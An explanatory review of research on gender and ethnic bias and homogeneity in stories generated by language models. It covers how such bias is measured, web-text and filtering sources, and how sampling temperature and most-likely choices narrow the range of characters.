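# Gender and ethnic bias, and the loss of diversity, in text generated by language models

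## How a language model writes a story, and how bias and diversity are measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to write stories, among other things. Researchers who study these stories mainly criticize them for bias and a loss of diversity. Bias means that characters of a given gender or ethnic group appear far more or less often than expected by some standard, or appear only in certain roles. Loss of diversity means that the stories resemble one another much more than stories by different people do. A reader will usually notice neither problem in a single story, but both show up when someone requests the same story many times and tallies the results.

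In *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024) tested four models from 2024 on 20 jobs. They asked each model 100 times per job for a 500-word "inspiring story" about, for example, a software engineer. In the US labour statistics they used, 80% of software engineers are men, compared with 1% in the stories by Gemini 1.5 Pro and none in those by Claude 3 Opus. Butchers and farmers were skewed the other way. In the Claude stories all of them were men, compared with a little over 70% in the statistics. The word "inspiring" may have pushed the models towards a particular kind of protagonist, so the exact percentages apply only to that request. The skew is visible only when many stories are counted, because a single story about a woman who writes software or a man who cuts meat is unremarkable.

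Those models have since been replaced, but newer ones also produce lopsided counts. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six recent models to create "a CEO in the United States", 30 times each, and got women in 77% to 100% of cases. With 30 responses per model, the margin of error at 77% is about 15 points, so even the lowest share is well above half.

Besides gender, researchers can count how often settings and character names recur. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models using prompts no more specific than "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and a character called Elias appeared in more than a quarter. In the most repetitive models that *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) covers, the most common names came up 30 to 75 times over 200 stories.

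### From web text to an assistant

The training that produces such a program starts with an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the procedure. At each point in the text, the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable in future. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each point is the next word. After trillions of these small corrections, the developers have a base model, which can continue any text plausibly and has had no other training.

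The same corrections, calculated in the same way, teach a model grammar, facts and social associations. Jurafsky and Martin give a few example sentences with the last word missing. A model can learn from one that lists roses, dahlias and peonies that these are flowers. If it is trained on enough sentences like "The professor said that he", it can also learn to expect professors to be men.

A base model is awkward to write with because it continues a request instead of answering it. Post-training, which covers everything developers do to the model after the base stage, turns it into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example instructions paired with good answers. Preference optimisation comes next. A person or a scoring model marks one of two answers to a request as better, and training moves the model towards that answer. Direct preference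 optimisation (DPO) is a common method. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Some developers restrict the rewards to tasks where a program can check the answer.

Most companies let outsiders use only the finished model, which makes it hard to tell which stage of training introduced a tendency. But the Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its Olmo 3 models and a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, and its report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents each stage of development. Olmo therefore appears in a large share of the experiments on where bias and sameness come from, although it is only one model family, trained with one recipe.

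### Drawing the words

A language model writes a story one word at a time. It computes probabilities for the next word, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model computes new probabilities based on all the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the opening "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" has a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. If the procedure picks "the", the next probabilities take "the" into account, so early picks affect later ones. Once an engineer in a story is named Elena, "she" becomes very likely for the next 500 words, which means that one or two picks near the start can determine a character's gender.

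How the procedure picks is a matter of settings:

- Greedy choice always takes the likeliest word, so the same request gives the same text every time.
- Temperature makes the draw follow the likely words more closely (low) or less closely (high): at a temperature of 0.5 the 44% for "all" becomes 59%, and at 0.1 it becomes 95%.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* likeliest words.
- Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of likeliest words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

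Developers need a compromise like this because greedy text is generic and repetitive, while a completely free draw lets in too many odd words. The settings also affect who appears in the stories. Suppose a model gives "she" a 60% probability and "he" 40% when choosing the word that determines an engineer's gender. Drawing in proportion to those probabilities makes the engineer a woman in about 60 of 100 stories, while greedy choice makes her a woman in all 100. Lecture slides from CMU (2025) give a similar example of a coin that lands tails 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all tails, though a typical sequence is mixed.

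Studies differ in the sampling settings they use. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared unrestricted sampling with top-k at 40, top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) kept the default settings because most users do. Researchers cannot adjust these settings on some newer models. Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that sells programmers access to models.

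### Who appears, and how

The count of women among the hundred engineers gives a representation share, the fraction of characters who belong to a group. This share doesn't measure portrayal, which is what the characters of that group do, what they feel, and what the narrator calls them. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), Lucy and Bamman found that stories by GPT-3, a model from 2020, mostly described feminine characters by their appearance and tied masculine ones to power. That could be true even in a collection with as many women as men.

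Researchers usually measure portrayal with other programs. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) scored each sentence of their stories for sentiment, which is how positive or negative the tone is, and for regard, which is how favourably the text presents the person socially. A cheerful paragraph about somebody in a demeaning position scores high on sentiment but low on regard.

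Even counting characters by gender or ethnicity takes some interpretation. Gadhia and colleagues could not rely on pronouns to identify gender, because 15.9% of the stories in which they had specified a gender were first-person narratives without gendered pronouns. They used a classifier model instead, and it recovered the specified gender in 90.5% of cases. Chen and colleagues inferred gender from the main character's name, which agreed with hand labels 98.77% of the time in a sample of 3,000. Mirza and colleagues had models answer 1 for female and 0 for male, with no other option, so the models had to label characters of unstated or non-binary gender as one or the other. Ethnicity is even harder to classify. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, told the models to give every character an ethnicity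 and then sorted the answers into four broad groups by descent, partly using tables of which population predominates in which country.

The results also depend on how the stories are requested. Dimgba and colleagues asked for 24 stories in a single request and got stories of one to three sentences. Since a model's next word depends on everything it has already written, the twenty-fourth character in such a batch depends on the other 23, and the model can vary the characters across the batch. Chen and colleagues opened 75 separate conversations per job, which is closer to 75 people each asking for a story. A balanced batch is therefore not evidence that people asking separately would get a balanced set of characters.

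Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, distinguish instance harm, which a single output causes, as a slur does, from distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. Their example is the phrase "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself, though a model that makes nearly all its unspecified doctors male is skewed. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a case that rules for single answers don't catch, in which a chatbot can obey a ban on stereotypes and never disparage women in science, yet hardly mention any when users ask about notable scientists. Zheng and colleagues observe that when a model invents a chief executive, no single output is an error, because a fictional character has no true gender for the model to get wrong.

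### Compared with what?

A share of 77% women is a bias only if it differs from a reference distribution, and researchers use several such distributions.

Labour statistics are the most common baseline. They record who holds a job now, usually in the United States, whereas human ratings record who people think holds it. Chen and colleagues took ratings on a scale from 1 (no association with men) to 7 (complete association) and converted them to percentages, so that a 4 becomes 50%. Over their 106 jobs, the median is 47.3% male in the labour statistics and 56.5% male in the ratings. Some of that gap may arise because the ratings come from a 2003 study and the statistics are from 2023.

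Dimgba and colleagues aimed for equal shares, requesting "equal and balanced" proportions. For two genders, that means half each. For ethnicity, the target depends on how the groups are defined. Zheng and colleagues point out that splitting one group in two gives its members a larger combined share, even though the people are the same. A target based on resident population avoids this problem because it counts people. For women among American chief executives, that target is 49.8%, compared with 33.0% from the labour statistics. Which figure a story should follow is a question of values as much as measurement.

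No census exists for plots, names and settings, so the natural comparison is with stories written by people. Hamilton and Mimno used 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, along with amateur stories from Reddit. The name "Elias" appears about 900 times as often per million words in the models' stories as in the novels. Researchers can also compare a model's stories with the text it was trained on, and they call it bias amplification when the stories are more lopsided than that text.

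### Two measures

Total variation distance measures the difference between two sets of shares as a single number. If 90 of 100 stories about a chief executive have a woman in the part and 10 have a man, while the labour statistics give 33% women and 67% men, the gap is 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57 for women and 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57 for men. The distance is half the sum of these gaps, ignoring their signs, because each extra story for one group is a missing story for another. Here it is 0.57, on a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap), so 57 of the 100 stories would need a man in the part instead of a woman to match the labour statistics. The distance between the same stories and equal shares is 0.40.

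Thaler and colleagues average this distance over 220 occupations. The distance doesn't show direction, so ninety men would also score 0.40 against equal shares. Chen and colleagues keep the sign by subtracting the reference share of men from the models' share and averaging over jobs, but then opposite errors cancel. Claude 3 Opus, for example, produces too few male engineers and too many male butchers, and these errors would partly offset each other.

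Similarity of content is measured with an embedding model, a separate neural network that turns each story into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean pairwise cosine similarity is the average of this cosine over all pairs of stories. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 answers per request, which makes 1,225 pairs. Most of their requests scored above 0.7, and the sample answers they print read like paraphrases of one another. Gadhia and colleagues subtract the similarity from 1 and report the result as diversity. The two teams' raw numbers are not comparable because they used different embedding models.

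The average measures homogeneity within a model if all the pairs come from that model, and homogeneity between two models if each pair contains one answer from each. Either way, it doesn't replace a count of characters by gender, because the two measure different things. A hundred stories with fifty female lighthouse keepers and fifty male ones have a total variation distance of zero from equal shares, even though all of them are about lighthouse keepers.

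### Three explanations

One explanation is that models reproduce the roles and proportions of the web text they learned from. A second is that models favour the likeliest scenario, so a modest majority in that text becomes a near-total majority in the stories. A third is that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes who appears in the stories and narrows the range of plots, whether or not the developers intend it.

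These explanations could all be partly true, and one may fit the gender counts while another fits the lighthouses. But they differ on points that experiments can test. One is whether the base model already has the skew or acquires it at a later stage, and another is whether the skew runs in the same direction as in the web text. Experiments can also test whether the missing people and plots return at a higher temperature, and whether the portrayal of characters changes when developers correct how many come from each group.

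## The view that stereotypes come from the web text

Suppose "he" follows "the engineer" three times as often as "she" does in the training text. A base model, which learns only to predict the next word, will then give "he" about three times the probability of "she" after "the engineer". If stereotypes come from the training text, a base model's skew should match the text's skew for each job. The model's skew should also form while it is learning the language, and editing the training text should change that skew.

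### How the text becomes lopsided

Men get more coverage than women. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to a count that Thaler and colleagues cite. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) examined OntoNotes, an annotated collection of text that researchers used to train older language software. Over 80% of the people referred to as "he" or "she" were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely to include a job title. A model trained on such text therefore gets few examples of women, and even fewer of women with jobs.

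The words near a job title matter as well as the totals. Researchers often measure this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear close together with how often they would if writers scattered them at random:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Suppose "nurse" appears in one passage in 1,000 and "she" in one passage in 10. By chance, both would appear in one passage in 10,000. If both appear in three passages in 10,000, they occur together three times as often as chance predicts, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1. A PMI of zero means no association. Language models have to pick up the same regularity to predict the next word well, although they don't calculate PMI.

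Writers also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, so "female surgeon" is a more familiar phrase than "male surgeon". Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied the captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from descriptions. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Across 62 jobs, captions were less likely to mention that someone was a woman in jobs where women were common (a correlation of −0.458).

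This habit changes what the plain job title means. If 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women, then at those two rates about 62 captions won't mention gender, and only six of those will be for pictures of women. Women are then 20% of all the mechanics but about 10% of those captioned simply "a mechanic". People asking for a picture or a story would usually type that plain title too.

### What the filters remove

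Before training on web text, developers delete pages that look like spam, obscenity or bad writing, and some groups lose far more text than others. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a corpus of 365 million documents built from a 2019 snapshot of the web. Its makers had deleted every document containing any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted the documents by dialect, using a program based on tweets and census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. Much of the deleted text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters covered medicine, law and politics.

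Many newer filters score quality with a model instead of a word list. Such a filter rates each page by its similarity to a reference collection that the developers consider good (*AboutMe*, 2024). Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language.

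The same team looked for African American Language in 12 training corpora. It made up 0.12% of the documents in Dolma, which the Allen Institute used for its first OLMo models, and 0.007% of those in RedPajama. These figures are probably too high. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts that the sorting program had rated most likely to contain it. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

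The numbers mostly show whose writing the filters remove, so their implications for stories are less obvious than they seem. A writer's dialect doesn't determine a character's ethnicity, and a page in mainstream English about a Black surgeon will usually pass the filters. Dodge and colleagues also found that pages with words for sexual orientation were much more likely to be deleted than pages with words for race or ethnicity.

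They may still affect how Black characters speak. The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were written by companies imitating the style on social media. They rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, although they agreed on that question no more than chance would predict.

### Comparing the text with the model

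The first studies of modern models examined only their outputs. Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, had GPT-2 complete openings such as "The woman worked as", and compared the results with those for men and for people of different races. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-3 in 2020 found that 83% of 388 occupations were more likely to be followed by a male word than a female one. Lucy and Bamman (2021) found that GPT-3's stories described feminine characters by their looks. These results were consistent with the idea that models copy stereotypes from their training text, but OpenAI had not released that text, so outsiders couldn't compare it with the outputs.

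Thaler and colleagues could examine the training text because OLMo 7B, an ancestor of Olmo 3, was released with its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents that mentioned it and counted gendered words such as "she", "his" and "husband" in the same sentence as the job. Only 28 of the jobs leaned female, the most female being homemaker, at 84.8%. Dolma resembles the American workforce, but for most jobs its share of women is lower than in US labour statistics.

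The team then had the model write about the same jobs from 23 prompts, of which 13 were neutral ("On a typical day, the plumber"), five flattering and five unflattering. With four sampling settings and 50 responses per combination, that came to about a million responses from the base model, and over three million including two post-trained versions. The team counted a response only if all its gendered words referred to the same gender.

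In the base model's responses, the share of women in each job correlated strongly with the share in Dolma, whatever the prompt type and sampling setting. Prompt type and sampling together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. For gender and jobs, this is about as direct as correlational evidence gets. The levels, however, did not match:

| | Average distance from equal shares | Average change in women's share from Dolma, in points |
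|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – |
| OLMo 7B (base) | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| OLMo 7B SFT (after supervised fine-tuning) | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct (after preference optimisation as well) | 0.25 | +27.1 |

With two genders, a distance of 0.25 from equal shares means a 75–25 split, and 0.35 means an 85–15 split. The base model was therefore more lopsided than its training text. Women's share fell most in farming, fishing and forestry (15.7 points) and in installation and repair (14.1), and rose only in cleaning.

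The Instruct version is as far from equal shares as Dolma is, but mostly in the other direction, towards women. Copying the web text can't account for this, or for the many women in newer models' stories. The model doesn't seem to have copied the later training data either, since that is also skewed towards men. In the examples for supervised fine-tuning, 61% of the gendered associations were male. In the preference data, the preferred answers were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones (an imbalance of 12.8% against 20.4%), and Thaler and colleagues suspect that training on this contrast pushed the model towards women.

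Some of the old pattern remained. The Instruct version gained more than 50 points for women in engineering and in the sciences, but only 10 in construction and 7 in repair. Part of the overall jump may come from the difference in prompts, because the base model completed sentences while the post-trained versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber".

If models learn stereotypes from what people write, they should share people's beliefs about jobs even where those beliefs differ from employment figures. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested this on four models released that year. They used ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. With "she", the models were 6.8 times as likely to pick the stereotypically female job, and with "he", 3.4 times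 as likely to pick the stereotypically male one. Their choices followed public perceptions more closely than labour statistics, and were more extreme than either. This fits the web-text view, but human raters often help train such assistants after they have learned from web text, so the stereotypes could also come from the raters' beliefs.

### When the association forms

If a model's skew comes from its training text, it should appear while the model is still learning. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) observed this in a small LSTM, an older type of model, which they trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. The model went through the text 40 times, and they saved copies of it along the way.

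Like other language models, the model represented each word as a list of numbers. About 30% of the way through the first pass over the training text, one position in that list became its main marker of gender. After about four passes, the number in that position was enough to separate male words from female ones with roughly 90% accuracy, compared with about 93% for the whole list. The number mainly identified female words. The model predicted masculine words by default and feminine words only after explicit evidence, much as writers say "female surgeon" but call a male surgeon just "surgeon".

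Jobs then moved along this scale at different speeds. "Nurse" became female earlier than "receptionist", though both ended up strongly female. The researchers attributed this to the text, where "nurse" appeared 783 times and "receptionist" only 66, and where "nurse" also had the higher PMI with female words. When they then erased gender information from the finished model's word lists, its bias on a sentence-comparison test fell, and the first three rounds of erasure did little damage to its general ability. This result shows that the representation causes the biased behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the representation came from the text.

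The same early timing appears in larger and more recent models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models from several families. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether Italy is full of lazy or diligent people, and measured how often a model gave the stereotyped version the higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, this preference rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, around when gains on general language tests began to level off, and changed little afterwards.

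They also compared the preferences with PMI in samples of the models' own training text. At the start of training, the two were unrelated. From step 2,000 onwards, models favoured the stereotype more strongly in the sentence pairs where the text also did, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. Post-training changed these preferences only slightly, and in different directions for different models. This is compatible with the swing towards women in OLMo 7B Instruct because the two studies measured different things. A model can write about many more female engineers and still give a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite.

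This evidence is still correlational, since both the text and the model could reflect some third thing, such as the structure of English. *Rewriting History* (2025) tested the view directly by swapping the gender of pronouns in training documents that mentioned stereotyped jobs. It measured bias by how much better a model did on sentences that fit the stereotype than on sentences that contradicted it. This gap shrank in models of both sizes tested, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs. Biderman and colleagues had found the same result in a different model family in 2023. These experiments are the strongest evidence for the web-text view because they changed only the text.

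Choosing different web text changes a model's bias much less than editing the text does. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained in the same way on different mixtures of sources and found that the models had broadly similar bias profiles. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral, but it raised the race scores on one benchmark and lowered them on the other. In one series, a mixture of two corpora produced a higher score than either corpus alone. The associations are apparently so widespread in English web text that models still learn them from the remaining sources when one is removed.

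### The thinner evidence on ethnicity

Much less of this work covers ethnicity, partly because ethnicity is harder to count. English pronouns often indicate gender but not ethnicity, so researchers have to rely on names, explicit labels or dialect. If writers label ethnicity mainly when they find it notable, the labels will miss most people in the group those writers treat as the default. Thaler and colleagues counted only gender, and list occupational bias against minorities as a subject for further work.

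There is plenty of evidence of ethnic skew in the outputs. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent over 1.5 million workers in 41 US occupations. Nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic, and Black workers were almost absent from many occupations. The patterns recurred across models from American, Chinese and French companies, which the researchers take as a sign of shared structural causes. The agreement between the models can't show which shared cause is responsible. Web text is an obvious candidate because the companies all draw on it, but all four models had also been through post-training and generate text by drawing likely words.

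Dodge and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between a model's bias and its training text. They tested a question-answering model whose base had trained on C4, using 294,000 questions about pairs of people from 15 ethnic groups. One question put an Arab woman and a Jewish woman in the same class and asked which of them drove badly. "Jewish" was among the groups the model favoured most, and "Arab" was among those it favoured least. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. These results fit the web-text view, but the comparison with C4 covers only two groups and measures sentiment, not which groups a model casts in roles such as housekeeper. Dodge and colleagues say that they have not shown a causal link.

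The benchmarks that Yahia and colleagues used include race, religion, nationality and other categories. For most categories, in both of the base models they checked, stronger associations in the text went with stronger preferences in the model. This comparison is broader than the one in C4, but it still concerns preferences between pre-written sentences. A count like the one for Dolma, but with ethnicity instead of gender and characters instead of sentence pairs, would be much better evidence.

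### How much of the amplification is real?

OLMo's base model was more lopsided than Dolma, the text it was trained on, which is puzzling if models copy their training text. One possible explanation is that models exaggerate the imbalances in that text. Another, from Seshadri and colleagues, is that comparing the model with its training text can be unfair.

They asked Stable Diffusion for 500 images per job with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training images whose captions mentioned the same job. For each job and prompt they calculated

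amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive number means that the generated images are further from an even split. The average was 12.57 points, which looks like serious exaggeration. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images but only 10% of the generated ones.

The prompts, however, never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Women made up 10% of the training images of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, the same share as in the generated images. Excluding gendered captions for every job reduced the average amplification to 8.66 points. Job words could also differ in meaning. Captions with the word "president" included presidents of companies and local associations, whereas the model mostly drew heads of state. Using only the ungendered captions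 most similar to the prompts reduced the average amplification further, to 4.35 points. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions that didn't state a gender. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing vague prompts with detailed captions.

The same problem probably affects the OLMo figures. An opening like "The mechanic works" doesn't mention gender, while the Dolma count includes every sentence about a "female mechanic". Some of the rise from 0.25 to 0.35 could therefore disappear in a fairer comparison. But gender-marked job titles can't explain the whole rise. They should make women's jobs look even more female in the outputs, because the openings leave out phrases like "male nurse" too. But women's share also fell by 5.6 points in personal care and service, a sector that leans female in Dolma.

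Counting nearby words also has problems. "The nurse thanked her husband" contains one female word and one male one, so it makes nurses look evenly split in the Dolma count. The researchers would discard a model's response containing the same sentence because it mixes genders, so they treat the corpus and the responses differently. The list of jobs also includes "model" and "conductor", which have other meanings. In experiments on other kinds of questions, frequency in the corpus alone did not predict which answer a model settled on.

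Word counts can also understate the influence of the text. In the Wikipedia corpus that van der Wal and colleagues used, the best PMI measure correlated at 0.33 with the real proportions of men and women in each job. The model's associations correlated at about 0.4, although it learned only from that text. It must have learned from patterns that a count of nearby pronouns misses, so a weak match between word counts and outputs would not rule out the text as the source.

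## The view that favouring the most probable scenario narrows the result

If OLMo's base model is more lopsided than its training text, one explanation is that the outputs favour whatever is already most probable. On this view, the stories should lean the same way as the training text, but further. For example, if 70% of the engineers in the training text are men, well over 70% of the engineers in the stories will be men. The same would happen to names, settings and plots, which would explain both why some groups of people are missing from the stories and why lighthouses recur in them.

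The base model's training objective doesn't by itself create such an excess. At each word, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose "he" follows some phrase 70% of the time and "she" 30%. If the model gives "he" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. It rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9 and grows without limit as q approaches 1, because the model then gives "she" a probability close to zero. A base model that has learned well therefore reproduces the proportions in its training text. Any narrowing must come from imperfect learning, from how words are sampled, or from later training that changes the probabilities.

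### From a majority to near-uniformity

Drawing the words is the simplest case because the effect of temperature follows from a formula. If a model has learned probabilities p and 1 − p for two outcomes, sampling at temperature T produces the first outcome with probability

p_T = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. If the model has learned a 70% share for one option, its odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the odds become 5.44 and the share rises to 84%. A temperature of 1 leaves the share unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy choice, which always picks the most probable option.

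| Learned share | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | a tie |
| 70% | 64% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 98% | 93% | 98% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature increases any majority but leaves an even split unchanged. Top-p sampling can have a similar effect. If "he" has a probability of 92% at the word that settles a character's gender, top-p at 0.9 keeps only "he", and the remaining 8% of characters disappear.

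This is a simplification, because real models apply temperature to each word, and a trait such as gender may not correspond to any single word. A low temperature favours the most probable word, which doesn't always belong to the group with the larger total share. Suppose an engineer's gender depends only on the first name, and the model gives one man's name a probability of 30% and seven women's names 10% each. At a temperature of 1, women have a 70% share. At 0.5, the man's name gets a weight of 0.09 and the women's names get 0.01 each, which reduces the women's share to 44%. Greedy choice makes every engineer a man.

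### Ten traits at once

The loss is much greater when characters differ in several ways. Take ten independent traits, such as gender, age group and region, each with a 70% majority version and a 30% minority version. The chance that a character has the majority version of all ten is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. Faithful sampling would therefore give about 97 of every 100 characters at least one minority trait, and the average character would have three. But the all-majority character is still more probable than any other, so a procedure that always picks the most probable combination produces that character every time.

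Ecologists have a measure for this kind of variety, the effective number of species, which Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, applies to language models. It is the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy as the actual community, where entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

and the effective number is e^H. One trait with a 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.611. Entropies of independent traits add up, so ten of them have 6.11, and e^6.11 is about 450. Faithful sampling thus gives roughly 450 effective combinations out of a possible 1,024. If the temperature formula is applied to each trait at 0.5, the number falls to about 75 and the all-majority character's share rises to 19%. Always choosing the mode leaves one.

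Real traits, such as a character's name, age and region, are correlated, so the true figures would be less extreme. But the arithmetic still explains how a collection can become nearly uniform even when no trait starts with an overwhelming majority.

### The likeliest label and the wrong total

The same problem arises outside fiction. American campaigns and researchers often want to know the race of registered voters, which many states don't record, so companies estimate it from details such as names and addresses. One widely used commercial file gives each voter a probability of belonging to each of five groups, then labels the voter with the most probable one. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) studies how this labelling affects the total for each group.

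They proved that giving each person the most probable label distorts the totals even when the probabilities are right on average. Suppose each of 100 voters has a 30% chance of being Black and a 70% chance of being white. About 30 are Black, but the most probable label for each voter is "white", so the totals include no Black voters. This is the theorem's extreme case, in which names and addresses carry no information beyond the overall proportions. If names and addresses identified everyone's race perfectly, there would be no distortion. In between, the overcount of any group can't exceed the probability that the model gives, on average, to groups other than the right one.

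In North Carolina, where voters can report their own race, the number of African Americans based on the labels was 28.2% lower than the number based on voters' own answers. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of that shortfall, and choosing the most likely label accounted for the other 11.9. Compared with the file's probabilities, the labels undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states. The direction of the error depended on which group was in the majority, so choosing the most likely label inflated the number of Asian voters in Hawaii and of African Americans in Washington, DC.

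Drawing each label at random according to its probability removed this distortion but labelled fewer individuals correctly (77.6% against 84.4%). This trade-off arises in classification, the subject of the theorem, because each voter has a true race. A fictional engineer has no true gender, so always choosing the most likely one distorts the proportions without making any story more accurate.

The term "bias amplification" also comes from classification. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a program to label the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training photographs but 16% in the program's labels for new ones. For the verb "tuning", the share of men rose from 87.8% to 100%. Over 212 activities, the gender imbalance grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities in which one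 gender already made up more than 70%. The program chose the highest-scoring combination of labels for each photograph, so when the picture left the gender unclear, it could choose the usual gender for that activity.

Later experiments suggest that choosing the likeliest label is only part of the cause. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups by turning some images into negatives, which let them control how strongly group and label went together. On simple pictures of clothing, they found no amplification when the two were unrelated or perfectly matched, and consistent amplification in between. The temperature formula similarly leaves 50% and 100% unchanged and pushes everything between them away from 50%. But amplification also varied with model size, the amount of training data and the length of training, even though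 every model used the same rule for choosing labels, so what the model has learned must matter too.

### When outputs return to the training data

People post what models write, and developers later collect it from the web to train new models. A small exaggeration could therefore grow with each generation. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate this with a collection of pictures of women in hospital clothes, twice as many of them nurses as doctors. If nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two, a model that picks the most likely label calls every woman in new pictures a nurse, so the next model trains on an even larger majority of nurses. A model that behaves like a sampler labels two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" and one third "doctor", which keeps the proportions the same.

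They also proved a limit on the drift. Suppose people add m new examples in each round and the current model adds k. If a newly trained model's share never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, then the total drift, however many rounds there are, stays below

δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is five times δ when models produce 80% of the new material and twice δ when they produce half. The result assumes that people keep contributing examples in the original proportions, which they might not do if they start to imitate what they read.

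To test this, they used the same collection of photographs as Zhao and colleagues and selected activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women, about 70% overall. The first model labelled 90% of the people in these activities as women. After 16 rounds, that figure was 97% when models labelled 80% of the new photographs and 95% when they labelled half. The formula set no useful limit here, because it multiplies the initial error of 20 points by five, which gives 100 points. Activities dominated by men also became more male. A different test used pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. The share of dogs rose by only 0.8 points, even when models labelled 80% of the new pictures. That classifier also picked the most probable label, but from the start its labels closely matched the proportions in its training data.

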